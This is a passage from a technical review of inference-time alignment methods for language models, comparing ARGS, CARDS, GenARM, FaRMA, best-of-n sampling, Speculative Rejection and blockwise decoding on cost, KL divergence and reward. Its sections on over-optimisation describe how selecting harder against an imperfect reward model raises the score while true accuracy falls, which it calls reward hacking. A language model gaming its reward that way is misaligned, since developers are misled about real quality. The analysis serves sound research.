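CARDS took eleven times as long as ARGS in the GenARM test but about half as long in the TL;DR test, mostly because ARGS's time relative to plain decoding changed. Xu and colleagues didn't time plain decoding in the GenARM test, but half of GenARM's time, or 3.6 seconds, is a reasonable estimate. With that estimate, ARGS took about twice as long as plain decoding and CARDS 24 times as long. In the TL;DR test, ARGS took 16 times as long as plain sampling and CARDS 8.5 times as long. ARGS's relative time therefore differs between the tests by a factor of more than seven, and CARDS's by a factor of less than three.

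The threshold for accepting a segment could account for the difference in CARDS. Rashid and colleagues set it to the average reward of the DPO model, and in an appendix they report what other thresholds do:

| Task | Threshold | Reward | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 1.04 | 1.68 ± 0.16 | 16 |
| TL;DR | 2.08 | 1.73 ± 0.16 | 17 |
| TL;DR | 4.25 | 2.16 ± 0.18 | 45 |
| TL;DR | 8.5 | 2.60 ± 0.19 | 78 |
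| HH | 0.865 | 1.68 ± 0.17 | 17 |
| HH | 1.73 | 1.92 ± 0.18 | 20 |
| HH | 4.25 | 2.81 ± 0.21 | 50 |
| HH | 8.5 | 2.41 ± 0.20 | 110 |

The time varies by a factor of about five on TL;DR and more than six on HH, so CARDS can be either faster or slower than unbatched ARGS. Xu and colleagues list their settings for ARGS and Transfer Q* but give no threshold for CARDS, so we can only guess that they used a stricter one. A reward model that scores on a different scale would have the same effect as a stricter threshold.

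The threshold also decides whether CARDS or FaRMA gets the higher reward. With a threshold of 4.25 on HH, CARDS reached a reward of 2.81, well above any other method in the main comparison, but took ten times as long as FaRMA. The comparison may favour CARDS in another way. The DPO average can serve as a threshold only if the model that guides CARDS scores on the same scale as the model that evaluates the results. The simplest explanation is that they were the same model. If so, CARDS optimised the same score that Rashid and colleagues used to judge it.

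The responses suggest that the high reward was partly misleading. One CARDS response to a question about being morally good turns into a passage on an HIV protein. Rashid and colleagues also generated ten responses to each prompt and used ROUGE-L, which is 1 for identical texts, to measure how much they overlapped. On HH, CARDS wrote almost the same response each time, with an overlap of 0.86, compared with 0.29 for plain sampling and 0.24 for FaRMA. On TL;DR, its overlap was 0.49, compared with 0.20 or 0.21 for the other methods tested.

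### Timings from 2026

More recent measurements widen the range for ARGS. In their work on reward shaping, Wang and colleagues report that ARGS took an average of 14.05 seconds per prompt with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B, reward models of the same size and ten candidates per step. That is about 110 milliseconds per token if the responses had 128 tokens, the length they use to illustrate their own method's overhead.

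*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* reports the total time to generate responses to 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks, using Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. ARGS scored 25 candidates per step and took 212 minutes on HH-RLHF, where responses had at most 150 tokens. That is 127 seconds per response, or at least 850 milliseconds per token.

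| Test | Language model and scorer, billion parameters each | k | ARGS, milliseconds per token | CARDS time relative to ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, HH | 7 | 10 | 60 | 11 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | 10 | About 110 | Not timed |
| Rashid and colleagues, TL;DR | 1 | 10 | 322 | 0.53 |
| Rashid and colleagues, HH | 2.8 | 10 | 434 | 0.77 |
| *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, HH | 8 | 25 | At least 850 | 0.44 |

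Measurements of the same method vary by a factor of fourteen, and the smallest models are among the slowest. Neither the parameter count nor k can explain this pattern. The slowest result is consistent with separate scorer calls, since 25 passes at 28 milliseconds each would take 0.7 seconds per token. But rereading the text for every candidate could take a similar time, so the timing alone doesn't identify the cause.

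The slowest test also times ARGS and best-of-n together, which the GenARM and FaRMA papers don't do:

| Method | HH-RLHF, minutes | ARC-Challenge, minutes | MMLU-Pro, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, k = 25 | 212 | 638 | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 201 | 1,092 | 1,293 |
| CARDS | 92 | 286 | 528 |

The model wrote longer responses on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, which are sets of multiple-choice questions. The break-even for k = 25 and equally large models is 13, so best-of-64 should take 4.9 times the arithmetic of ARGS with a cache. But it took slightly less time than ARGS on HH-RLHF and MMLU-Pro, and 1.7 times as long on ARC-Challenge. Best-of-64 also did better than ARGS on all five quality benchmarks for this model, though the difference on ARC-Challenge was within the error. On HH-RLHF, for example, it scored 8.67 out of 10 from a judging model, compared with 8.12 for ARGS and 8.03 for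 plain decoding.

This doesn't show that best-of-n is better than guidance in general, because ARGS relies on an ordinary reward model's scores for unfinished text and apparently ran inefficiently here. Best-of-64 was also much slower than it should have been, taking about 120 seconds per prompt for responses of at most 150 tokens. By the estimates above, a full batch on an idle GPU should take only a few seconds. CARDS was faster than both, and was also faster than ARGS in the FaRMA test. Ruqi Zhang, one of the paper's two authors, is also an author of CARDS and presumably knew how to configure it.

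These measurements, published in 2026, cover 8-billion-parameter models from 2024 and 2025. They don't show how the methods compare on the much larger models that companies now offer.

### GenARM against best-of-16

Rashid and colleagues didn't evaluate best-of-n, on the grounds that CARDS had already achieved a higher reward at lower inference cost. Their appendix includes two sample responses from best-of-n, but they don't report its reward or time. Because the performance of CARDS depends so much on its threshold, it remains unclear how FaRMA would compare with best-of-n.

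Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with best-of-16 on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges pairs of responses. They used Tulu 2, an open model family, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. GenARM, ARGS and best-of-16 all used 7-billion-parameter reward models. The judge compared each method's responses with those of the unguided 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2. GenARM won more often than best-of-16 at every size, both in the raw win rate and in the length-controlled rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer responses. GenARM also beat best-of-16 in direct comparisons.

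ARGS did poorly on these longer responses. With the reward weight of 1.5 from the earlier test, it produced gibberish, so Xu and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.4, the largest value that avoided this. GenARM outperformed DPO training at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of DPO's improvement without training the large model.

GenARM's advantage over best-of-16 is less clear when each is compared with GPT-4. GenARM had the higher raw win rate, but best-of-16 had the higher length-controlled win rate, which even surpassed that of the 70-billion-parameter DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's short responses, which they think are scored too favourably after length correction when the opponent's responses are long. GenARM's raw lead may also come partly from longer responses. But GenARM won the direct comparisons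 even after the correction for length, so the evidence favours it overall.

Xu and colleagues write that best-of-16 needs "16 times more inference time on the base LLMs", but they didn't time it. The figure matches the amount of computation, since sixteen responses take sixteen times the arithmetic of one. It would match the waiting time only if the program generated the candidates one after another or if the server were full. On an idle GPU with enough memory to generate all sixteen in one batch, best-of-16 could finish before GenARM when the language model and the scorer both have 7 billion parameters. With the 70-billion-parameter model, GenARM would probably finish first, since the scorer adds about 10% to each step and best-of-16 still has to wait for its longest candidate.

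## When does more computation stop giving better responses?

Extra candidates in best-of-n sampling bring smaller and smaller improvements. Beyond some point they can make the response worse, because the reward model used to select it is imperfect. Token-level guidance also depends on an imperfect scorer, and uses it at every token.

### What a larger n buys

Consider a response that outscores a fraction u of everything the frozen model might write. It wins only if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and it has n chances to appear among the candidates. Best-of-n therefore multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* derives a general version of this ratio that also covers repeated responses. Under the frozen model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the KL formula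 from the first section follows from a short integral:

KL = ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) × ln(n u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence. It is exact if the frozen model practically never writes the same response twice. Repeated responses make the divergence smaller, and a model that always gives the same response has a divergence of zero at any n.

The bound on the output's KL divergence from the frozen model is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.9 nats for n = 128 (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). Eight times the computation raises the bound by only about two nats.

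The reward grows slowly too. Raman, Asi and Kale (2026) prove in *AdaBoN* that an additional candidate never adds more expected reward than the previous one, for any distribution of rewards with a finite average. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 16 candidates averages 1.77 standard deviations above a single response and the best of 128 averages 2.59, so the first 15 extra candidates add more than twice as much reward as the next 112.

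### Over-optimisation

These gains are in the reward model's score, not necessarily in quality. Suppose the frozen model answers a question correctly 50% of the time. Another 49.9% of its answers are wrong and score lower than any correct answer, and the remaining 0.1% are wrong but score higher than any correct answer. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer with probability 0.999^n − 0.499^n, which is the chance that none of the n candidates is a high-scoring wrong answer, minus the chance that all of them are low-scoring wrong answers.

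| n | KL bound, nats | Average score, standard deviations above a single response | Correct answers in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.03 | 93% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.77 | 98% |
| 128 | 3.9 | 2.59 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 37% |

Accuracy peaks at nine candidates and drops below that of a single response at about 700. A flaw that affects one answer in a thousand hardly matters when there are few candidates, but a large enough search will nearly always include an affected answer. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

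Real models behave similarly. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-n with several language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As n grew, the reward model's score kept rising, while accuracy rose and then fell. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* found the same pattern in three other models, using 512 responses to each of 1,319 problems. Both papers used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, and the one in the second paper has only 1.4 billion parameters. A more accurate reward model should allow a larger n before accuracy falls.

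### Two theories of best-of-n

Huang and colleagues asked whether a better method could avoid the decline. They assume that a method can draw responses from the frozen model, see their probabilities and score them, and that the true reward is a number nobody can observe. They measure the reward model's error as the average squared difference between its score and the true reward, over responses from the frozen model. They also need a measure of how readily the frozen model produces the responses of some better model π*, which they call coverage:

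C = the average of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses y from π*

If π* always gives one particular answer and the frozen model gives it once in 16 tries, C is 16. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the expected reward of any method falls short of π* by at least

¼ × √(C × squared error)

With C = 16 and a squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is 0.1, however much computation the method uses.

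Best-of-n with a well-chosen n can match the best achievable guarantee, but only if the ratio π*/π_ref stays below a fixed limit for every response. If the ratio is only moderate on average, best-of-n does worse than the best possible method. Huang and colleagues therefore propose InferenceTimePessimism, which randomly accepts or rejects candidates in a way that penalises large departures from the frozen model. They prove that this method is optimal when the ratio is moderate on average, and that adding candidates doesn't make it worse.

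Sriraman and Block dispute the assumptions, although Block is an author of both papers. Developers can rarely observe a numerical reward, but they can ask which of two responses people prefer. The 2026 paper therefore measures a method by its win rate against the frozen model. It defines the reward model's error, ε, as the share of response pairs from the frozen model on which the reward model disagrees with the true preference. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error, but not ε or which response best-of-n selects.

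Sriraman and Block also replace coverage with a quantity E_M, the total amount by which π*'s probabilities exceed M times the frozen model's. It is zero if π* makes no response more than M times as likely. They prove that, up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of π*'s by at most

n × ε × ln(1/ε) + E_M, with M = n / ln(1/ε)

The first term represents over-optimisation and grows with n. The second shrinks as n grows, because more candidates make it easier to find the responses π* would give. No method can improve on the best balance between the two by more than a logarithmic factor, so best-of-n with the right n is close to optimal.

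The first term arises because best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely, so wrong judgements also become at most n times as frequent. If the reward model misjudges 1% of ordinary pairs, it misjudges at most 16% of the comparisons between a best-of-16 winner and an ordinary response. But even the best reward model in Nikulkov's tests misjudged 6.5% of pairs, which makes the bound 104%, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem explains why quality rises and then falls, but it doesn't show where the peak is.

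The two results are compatible because one concerns expected reward and the other concerns win rate. In the worst case for expected reward, a few responses have very high rewards but the frozen model rarely writes them. Misjudging these responses greatly lowers expected reward but hardly changes the win rate. Where rewards are only 0 or 1, as with mathematics answers, the two goals coincide, and Huang and colleagues also find that tuned best-of-n is optimal. Sriraman and Block add that in the 2025 paper's experiments, tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more complicated method or needed fewer samples.

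Win rate suits ordinary chat, where most responses are acceptable and people want the better one. It is less suitable for safety, because a response with dangerous medical advice counts as one lost comparison, just as a dull response would. A developer worried about rare but very harmful responses has more reason to use expected reward, and the 2025 result still holds for that goal.

Sriraman and Block also offer a simple way to prevent the decline. The program draws n candidates and returns a random one from the top n/M, where M is a fixed number. In the example above, with n = 1,000 and M = 16, it picks at random from the top 63 candidates. About one of them is misleading, so accuracy is 98% instead of 37%. But best-of-16 reaches the same accuracy with a sixtieth of the computation. The change keeps a large n from reducing accuracy, but the extra candidates bring no benefit, and the developer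 still has to choose M.

### Choosing n

The score keeps rising after true quality peaks, so finding the right n requires some information about true quality. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, published in October 2026, shows how to get this information from an ordinary log of prompts, each with one response and a measure of how well that response worked. For each prompt, the program draws fresh responses and uses the fraction that score lower than the logged one as an estimate of u. It then weights the logged outcome by n × u^(n−1). With n = 16, a response that beats 99% of the fresh ones gets a weight of almost 14, and one that beats half of them gets a weight close to zero.

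The average of the weighted outcomes estimates how well best-of-16 would have worked. The same fresh responses can be used to make this estimate for every other n up to the size of the pool. The full method also uses a model that predicts outcomes, which makes the estimate less noisy, and it corrects for that model's errors.

The developer can then choose the n with the highest estimate. A more cautious rule chooses the n whose improvement over a single response has the highest lower confidence bound, and keeps n = 1 if no bound is positive. In a test on GSM8K with Qwen3.5-4B and the OpenAssistant reward model, a fixed n of 256 often gave lower accuracy than a single response. The cautious rule made fewer harmful choices than choosing the highest estimate. Its guarantee holds only for large logs, and the estimates become less precise at large n because they depend mostly on a few high-scoring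 responses.

Using the same n for every prompt still wastes computation on easy ones. Raman and colleagues give an example with two prompts and a budget of 50 samples. Each sample succeeds 95% of the time on the first prompt and 5% on the second. With 25 samples each, the expected number of prompts solved is 1.72. If the program instead draws ten samples for each prompt and then gives the remaining 30 to whichever is still unsolved, the expected number rises to 1.87, because the hard prompt usually gets 40 attempts and the easy one hardly ever needs more than ten.

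Their method, AdaBoN, extends this to rewards on a continuous scale:

1. Draw a small number of responses to each prompt and score them.
2. Fit a smooth curve to each prompt's scores.
3. Use the curves to estimate how much each additional sample would raise the best score for each prompt.
4. Assign the remaining samples one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest expected gain.
5. Generate all of the assigned samples together.

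Because the gain from each additional sample shrinks, assigning samples one at a time would be optimal if the curves were exact. AdaBoN needs only two rounds of generation, so it adds little waiting time. Raman and colleagues tested it with 12 pairs of language and reward models on 50 batches of prompts. It usually beat an equal division of the same budget, and it remained competitive when the equal division had 20% more samples. However, it needs several prompts at once, and Raman and colleagues designed it for small batches with many samples per prompt, as on a personal device.

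Step 3 requires predictions about scores higher than any the program has seen. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) argue that AdaBoN's smooth curves are unreliable for such predictions. They assume instead that the highest rewards follow the upper end of a bell curve, whatever shape the rest of the distribution has. Their method calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that bell curve from the average and variance of the top-scoring samples. The predicted best-of-n reward is then μ + σ × E(n), where E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. If μ is 2 and σ is 1.5, the prediction is 4.6 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 128.

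If the assumption holds, the error shrinks roughly as √(ln n / m), where n is the number of candidates and m is the number of samples used for the prediction. Predicting for 16,384 candidates instead of 128 increases the error by only about 40%. In support of the assumption, Li and colleagues found that the upper end of the rewards fitted a bell curve well for two partial solutions to a competition problem, with 5,000 rewards for each. The assumption would fail for a reward with only two values, right or wrong.

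AdaBoN and the prediction from the upper tail both aim for a higher reward-model score, so neither can detect over-optimisation. Both could assign extra samples to a prompt because the reward model overrates some of its responses. A developer could use the October 2026 method to find a safe average n and AdaBoN to divide the samples among prompts, but the prompts given the most samples could still pass the point where more samples make their responses worse.

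### What a score for unfinished text means

In token-level guidance, the developer must also decide what the score of an unfinished response should measure. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't determine this. Rashid and colleagues illustrate the problem in their 2024 paper with a reward model that scores every unfinished text zero and every finished text correctly. Its training loss is perfect, but it gives all candidates for the next token the same score until the last one. A 500-token response would therefore follow the frozen model for 499 tokens, even though the reward model runs at every token.

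Their remedy, PARGS, cuts both responses in each training pair at the same token, gives each prefix the label of its full response, and applies the preference loss to the two prefixes. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores are then no longer arbitrary, because the difference between two prefixes' scores predicts how often a response that starts with the first is preferred to one that starts with the second. In the 2024 tests, PARGS earned higher rewards than ARGS on summaries, but GPT-4 preferred best-of-10 to PARGS in just over half of its comparisons on dialogue and general instructions.

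Training on prefixes leaves two problems. The first is that a prefix's score depends on how its continuations did in the training comparisons. Rashid and colleagues construct a case with three comparisons in the FaRMA paper. The best response, which begins with prefix A, beats a response that begins with prefix B. Two poor responses that also begin with A lose to the same B response. A wins only one comparison in three, so its score ends up 0.69 lower than B's, even though the best response begins with A.

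The second problem is that training on prefixes doesn't lead to the target distribution for whole responses. Rashid and colleagues prove that the guided probability of the next token is proportional to a ratio of two target distributions, one for texts of the current length and one for texts one token shorter.

### The average ending or the best one?

Controlled decoding's scores don't depend on preference data, because they are average rewards over the frozen model's own continuations. The FaRMA paper gives a counterexample for this method too. Prefix A, from the earlier example, leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance, while prefix B always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the scorer ranks B higher, although the best response begins with A. FaRMA is designed to score prefixes by their maximum reward, so it ranks A higher.

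Rashid and colleagues conclude that the value of a prefix shouldn't depend on the frozen model, since that is the model they want to improve. But the frozen model also helps write the rest of the response. If guidance stopped after this token, choosing A would earn 0 on average and choosing B would earn 4, so the average would be the right target. If guidance continues, A is better only if the program then reaches the good ending more than five times in six. Suppose a single later token decides between the two endings and the scorer rates both correctly. With λ = 1, guidance picks the good ending almost every time. With λ = 0.1, it picks the good ending 77% of the time, so A earns 3.2 on average, less than B's 4.

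*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact value of a prefix when the objective is high reward without too much KL divergence. This value is the soft value function from the first section, β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β). For B it is 4 at every β. For A it is 5.3 when β = 1, 4.6 when β = 2 and 1.7 when β = 10, and it falls below 4 when β reaches about 3. Which prefix is better therefore depends on how heavily the objective penalizes drifting from the frozen model.

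The better choice also depends on the number of attempts. Li and colleagues rank unfinished responses by the expected best reward from N completions. For A, this is 0 with one completion, 3 with two and 4.5 with three, so A becomes the better choice at three.

FaRMA's target goes wrong most clearly when the good ending is very unlikely. Suppose that after A, the frozen model got the reward of 6 only once in a million times and −6 otherwise. FaRMA's target would still be 6, while the exact value with β = 1 would be −5.8. A program that samples from the ten likeliest tokens might never reach the good ending, but the high score would still lead it to choose A. FaRMA's theorem correctly identifies which prefix can lead to the best response, but it doesn't show that the program will find that response.

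### One wrong choice or a small bias at every token

In best-of-n, the reward model scores finished responses and the program selects one. A scoring error matters only if it changes which response is selected, and it can make a bad response at most n times as likely as in ordinary sampling, regardless of the response's length. In token-level guidance, a small error can recur at every token.

Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, which the frozen model uses equally often. The reward is 1 for a text without c and 0 otherwise, so a correctly guided model should write a and b equally often. Suppose the scorer overrates every text that ends in a by 10%. The program then writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a 500-token response, this means about 262 a's instead of 250, which is hard to notice because the number normally varies by about 11 between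 responses. In an 8,000-token response, it means about 4,190 instead of 4,000, with a normal variation of 45, so almost every response would have unusually many a's compared with correctly guided ones. All of them would still earn the full reward because none contains c, so the harm is a drift in style or content that the reward doesn't measure.

In their second example, the gain in reward is lost as well. The vocabulary is 0 and 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and the correctly guided model writes 1 about 73% of the time. The scorer's values are correct but arrive one token late, so both candidates for the next token get the same score. The program then writes 1 only half the time, like the frozen model.

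Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the scorer is the exact value function for some other reward, longer responses add no error beyond the scorer's own. Such a scorer guides the model accurately towards a slightly wrong goal. To meet this condition, the exponentiated value of each text must equal the average of the exponentiated values of its one-token extensions, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities. The scorer that overrates *a* fails this condition. FaRMA's training enforces a similar equality, but with the maximum instead of the average, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

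For scorers that fail the condition, Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a method that sometimes deletes the latest token and tries again. A low score after a token can lead VGB to delete that token, which helps even when the scorer is one step late. They prove that this prevents the error from growing with length for a broad class of scorer errors, but generating tokens that are later deleted takes extra computation.

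Best-of-n has the opposite weakness, because it can return only responses that the frozen model already writes. In the three-token example, about one in 3,300 20-token responses has no c, so best-of-n would need thousands of candidates to find one reliably. At 500 tokens, no practical number would be enough. Even with the biased scorer, token-level guidance avoids c at every step, so it needs only one response. When the desired quality is this rare, token-level guidance is worth using despite some accumulated bias. When a fair share of the frozen model's responses are already good, best-of-n can find one among a handful of candidates and avoids the bias.

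## What is saved by stopping candidates early, choosing in blocks or guiding only some tokens?

Best-of-n sampling uses most of its computation to generate responses that it then discards, and token-level guidance often scores alternatives where only one next token is sensible. Several methods avoid part of this waste by choosing between candidates more than once per response or less than once per token. Some of them reduce memory use or waiting time but require more arithmetic, so it matters which of these a published saving refers to.

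### Dropping weak candidates as memory fills

Speculative Rejection, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, is best-of-n with a batch that shrinks. It uses an ordinary full-response reward model and works as follows:

1. Choose an initial batch size from the available memory and the length of the prompt. The batch is deliberately too large for all its responses to be completed in memory.
2. Generate all the candidates in parallel until their caches have nearly filled the memory.
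3. Score every candidate as it stands.
4. Stop the lowest-scoring fraction α and free the memory that their caches occupied.
5. Continue with the rest, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until every remaining candidate is finished. Return the one with the highest score.

With α = 0 and an initial batch of n, the method is ordinary best-of-n. Raising α leaves fewer candidates and fewer scoring rounds, which makes it faster but usually lowers the final reward.

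Suppose an 80 GB card holds a language model and a reward model with 8 billion parameters each. The remaining 48 GB can hold the caches of about 366,000 tokens. The table shows 5,000 candidates for a 500-token response with α = 0.5, leaving out the prompt.

| Round | Candidates | Length reached, tokens | New tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 73 | 365,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 146 | 182,500 |
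| 3 | 1,250 | 293 | 183,750 |
| 4 | 625 | 500 | 129,375 |

The language model generates about 861,000 tokens, 34% of the 2.5 million that best-of-5,000 needs. The saving is smaller for the reward model because it scores the surviving candidates again in every round. It processes 1.4 million response tokens, 56% as many as in best-of-5,000. If it also reprocesses a 200-token prompt each time, the total is 3.3 million tokens, only slightly below the 3.5 million for best-of-5,000.

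Speculative Rejection makes a very large n possible on one GPU. But even with a shared prompt, generation and scoring for this answer together take more than 70 seconds on a GPU that sustains 500 trillion FLOPs per second, and the user sees no text until the end.

Stopping candidates early works only if their early scores predict their final ones. Nikulkov's reward models could barely predict which half-response people would prefer, but early stopping only requires the early score to predict the same reward model's final score, which is easier. In one example, the prompt is a request for the best way to hack into someone's bank account. A response that began with a refusal scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 when complete, while one that began to explain the method scored −1.88 and then −0.50.

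For that prompt, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 responses and scored each after 256 tokens. They calculate that stopping every response that then scored below the eventual winner would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without losing the winner. This is an ideal figure, because the winner isn't known until the responses are finished.

The 85.5% saving is also hard to reconcile with the 256 tokens already generated for each candidate. If all the responses were longer than 256 tokens, they would have to average at least 1,766 tokens for the total saving to be that large. The calculation may count only the tokens after the 256th.

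### How many GPUs does the same reward take?

With Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Speculative Rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-n would need 16 to 32 GPUs to match at similar latency. Sun and colleagues found that one 80 GB H100 could complete at most 120 candidates at once, so 16 to 32 GPUs correspond to an n of 1,920 to 3,840.

The number of GPUs depends heavily on that limit of 120. By the memory formula, the same card can hold more than 700 candidates of 500 tokens, so three to six cards should be enough for responses of that length. Speculative Rejection also ran on a purpose-built system that reserves cache memory in advance, while best-of-n used the standard generation function of Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is less efficient for some models.

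A second experiment replaced the reward model with the language model's own average log-probability for the response, so it needed no separate scorer. Speculative Rejection took 0.43 times as much GPU time as best-of-120 with Mistral-7B, about the same with Llama 3 8B, and 2.4 times as much with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the speedup on Mistral-7B to the library's inefficient handling of that model's attention.

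Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare each method's responses with those of best-of-120. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-960 | 67.5 | 59.2 | 50.4 | 59.0 |
| Best-of-1,920 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 51.9 | 62.5 |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1 | 59.2 | 53.4 | 62.9 |
| Speculative Rejection, α = 0.5 | 69.4 | 73.6 | 55.5 | 66.2 |

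Speculative Rejection has the highest average, but on Mistral-7B it did worse than best-of-1,920. Its 14-point lead on Llama 3 8B is puzzling, because a method that discards candidates early can at best return the same response as full best-of-n with the same initial batch. A larger initial batch or less over-optimisation could explain part of the lead. Chance could also explain part of it, since each win rate comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about five points.

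The gains are smallest for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Sun and colleagues explain that this model writes shorter responses, so memory fills less often and there are fewer rounds in which to drop candidates. Chat models are also instruction-tuned, so the larger gains on the two base models may not carry over to them.

### Choosing a block at a time

The token scorer from controlled decoding can also judge short blocks of text. In the blockwise version by Mudgal and colleagues, the program repeats these steps:

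1. Sample K continuations of M tokens each from the frozen model.
2. Score the response so far with each continuation appended.
3. Keep the continuation with the highest score and discard the others.
4. Stop once the kept continuation contains the end-of-sequence token.

If M equals the length of the whole response, this is best-of-K, with the token scorer used to choose the response. If M is 1, the program samples K single tokens and keeps the best. This is close to token-level guidance, but it has no λ to weigh the score against the model's own probabilities. In the example with "No", "Perhaps" and "Yes", keeping the best of K = 4 tokens gives probabilities of 6%, 35% and 59%, while guidance with λ = 2 gave 23%, 31% and 46%.

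The language model generates K tokens for every token the user receives, so it does about K times the arithmetic of plain decoding, whatever the block size. Mudgal and colleagues therefore describe the throughput as similar to that of best-of-K. The block size changes the other overheads, as the table shows for K = 4, a 200-token prompt, a 512-token response and 22 milliseconds per token.

| M | Seconds before any text, excluding scoring | Most tokens in the language model's cache | Tokens the scorer reads without a cache | KL bound, nats |
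|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 715 | 934,912 | 326 |
| 32 | 0.7 | 808 | 30,208 | 10.2 |
| 128 | 2.8 | 1,096 | 8,320 | 2.5 |
| 512 | 11.3 | 2,248 | 2,848 | 0.6 |

With blocks of 32 tokens, a user sees the first text in under a second instead of after 11 seconds. The blocks are also equal in length, so the program no longer waits for an unusually long candidate. But it can't take back a block it has already shown, even if the response later goes wrong.

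Choosing in blocks saves more memory as the response gets longer, provided the program stores the accepted text only once. In the earlier example, sixteen complete candidates of 32,000 tokens needed 67 GB of cache. Sixteen blocks of 32 tokens at the end of one such response need 4.3 GB, because only the latest block exists in sixteen versions. A scorer with its own cache reads about 2,250 tokens at every block size in the table, but without a cache, the number of tokens it reads rises quickly as the blocks get smaller.

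The KL divergence, whose upper bound is in the last column, limits how small the blocks can be. Each choice among K blocks can add as much divergence as best-of-K, so the bound grows with the number of blocks. With four candidates per block, the bound reaches 10 at M = 32, and Mudgal and colleagues saw significant overfitting beyond that level. At M = 1, the actual divergence is far below the bound because the four sampled tokens are often identical.

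### Where the tenfold saving comes from

Mudgal and colleagues report that choosing in blocks can match the reward of best-of-K with up to ten times fewer candidates. Their evidence comes from a test in which PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, responded to Reddit conversations and the reward was the length of the response. Six candidates per block produced about the same average length and KL divergence as best-of-50.

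The KL formulas suggest how this was possible. The KL bound is 2.93 for best-of-50 and 0.96 for one choice among six, so the responses must have averaged about three blocks. Three choices among six allow 216 combinations, but the program generates only as many tokens as for best-of-6.

This method works unusually well when the reward is length, because length contains no noise and a scorer can often predict early whether a response will be long. With rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also for summaries, blockwise choice clearly improved on token-level guidance, which brought little benefit, but it did not match best-of-K. The scorer may be the weak point, since it identified the preferred of two complete dialogue responses 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that best-of-K uses.

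Smaller blocks generally gave a worse balance between quality and KL divergence. Mudgal and colleagues tested blocks of only up to 32 tokens because they expected longer ones to lose the efficiency advantage over best-of-K.

On a model that had already had DPO training, blockwise choice with eight candidates per block achieved about the same balance as it did with 32 on the original model. With four candidates each, however, blockwise choice and best-of-K did equally well on the DPO model, so the only advantages of blocks were that text could appear sooner and the caches could be smaller.

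### Resampling a segment until it passes

Fixed blocks can end in the middle of a phrase, where an ordinary reward model has trouble judging them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, present CARDS, which lets the language model's uncertainty decide where a segment ends. The measure is the entropy of the next token,

H = −Σ_v π_ref(v) log π_ref(v)

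which is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. A model that gives "No" 50%, "Perhaps" 30% and "Yes" 20% has an entropy of 1.03 nats. If it gives its three options 95%, 3% and 2%, the entropy is 0.23. Language models tend to be confident within a phrase and less certain at the start of a new one, so a high entropy is a reasonable sign that a phrase has just ended.

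CARDS generates tokens until the entropy of the next one reaches a threshold, or until the segment reaches a maximum length such as 32 tokens. The reward model then scores the whole response so far. The program accepts the segment with probability

min(1, exp((r − τ)/β))

where r is the score and τ is the reward threshold. If it rejects the segment, it generates another from the same point. Suppose τ is 1.5 and a segment brings the score to 1.2. With β = 0.5 the program accepts it 55% of the time, and with β = 0.1 only 5% of the time.

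The threshold in CARDS rises as the response gets longer, because longer partial responses tend to score higher. It starts between the reward model's score for the prompt alone and the final target r*, then rises linearly to r*. True rejection sampling would compare each segment with the highest possible reward, which would reproduce the target distribution but could require a huge number of attempts. CARDS finishes sooner because it compares each segment with a reward the model can realistically reach, but it treats all segments above the threshold alike.

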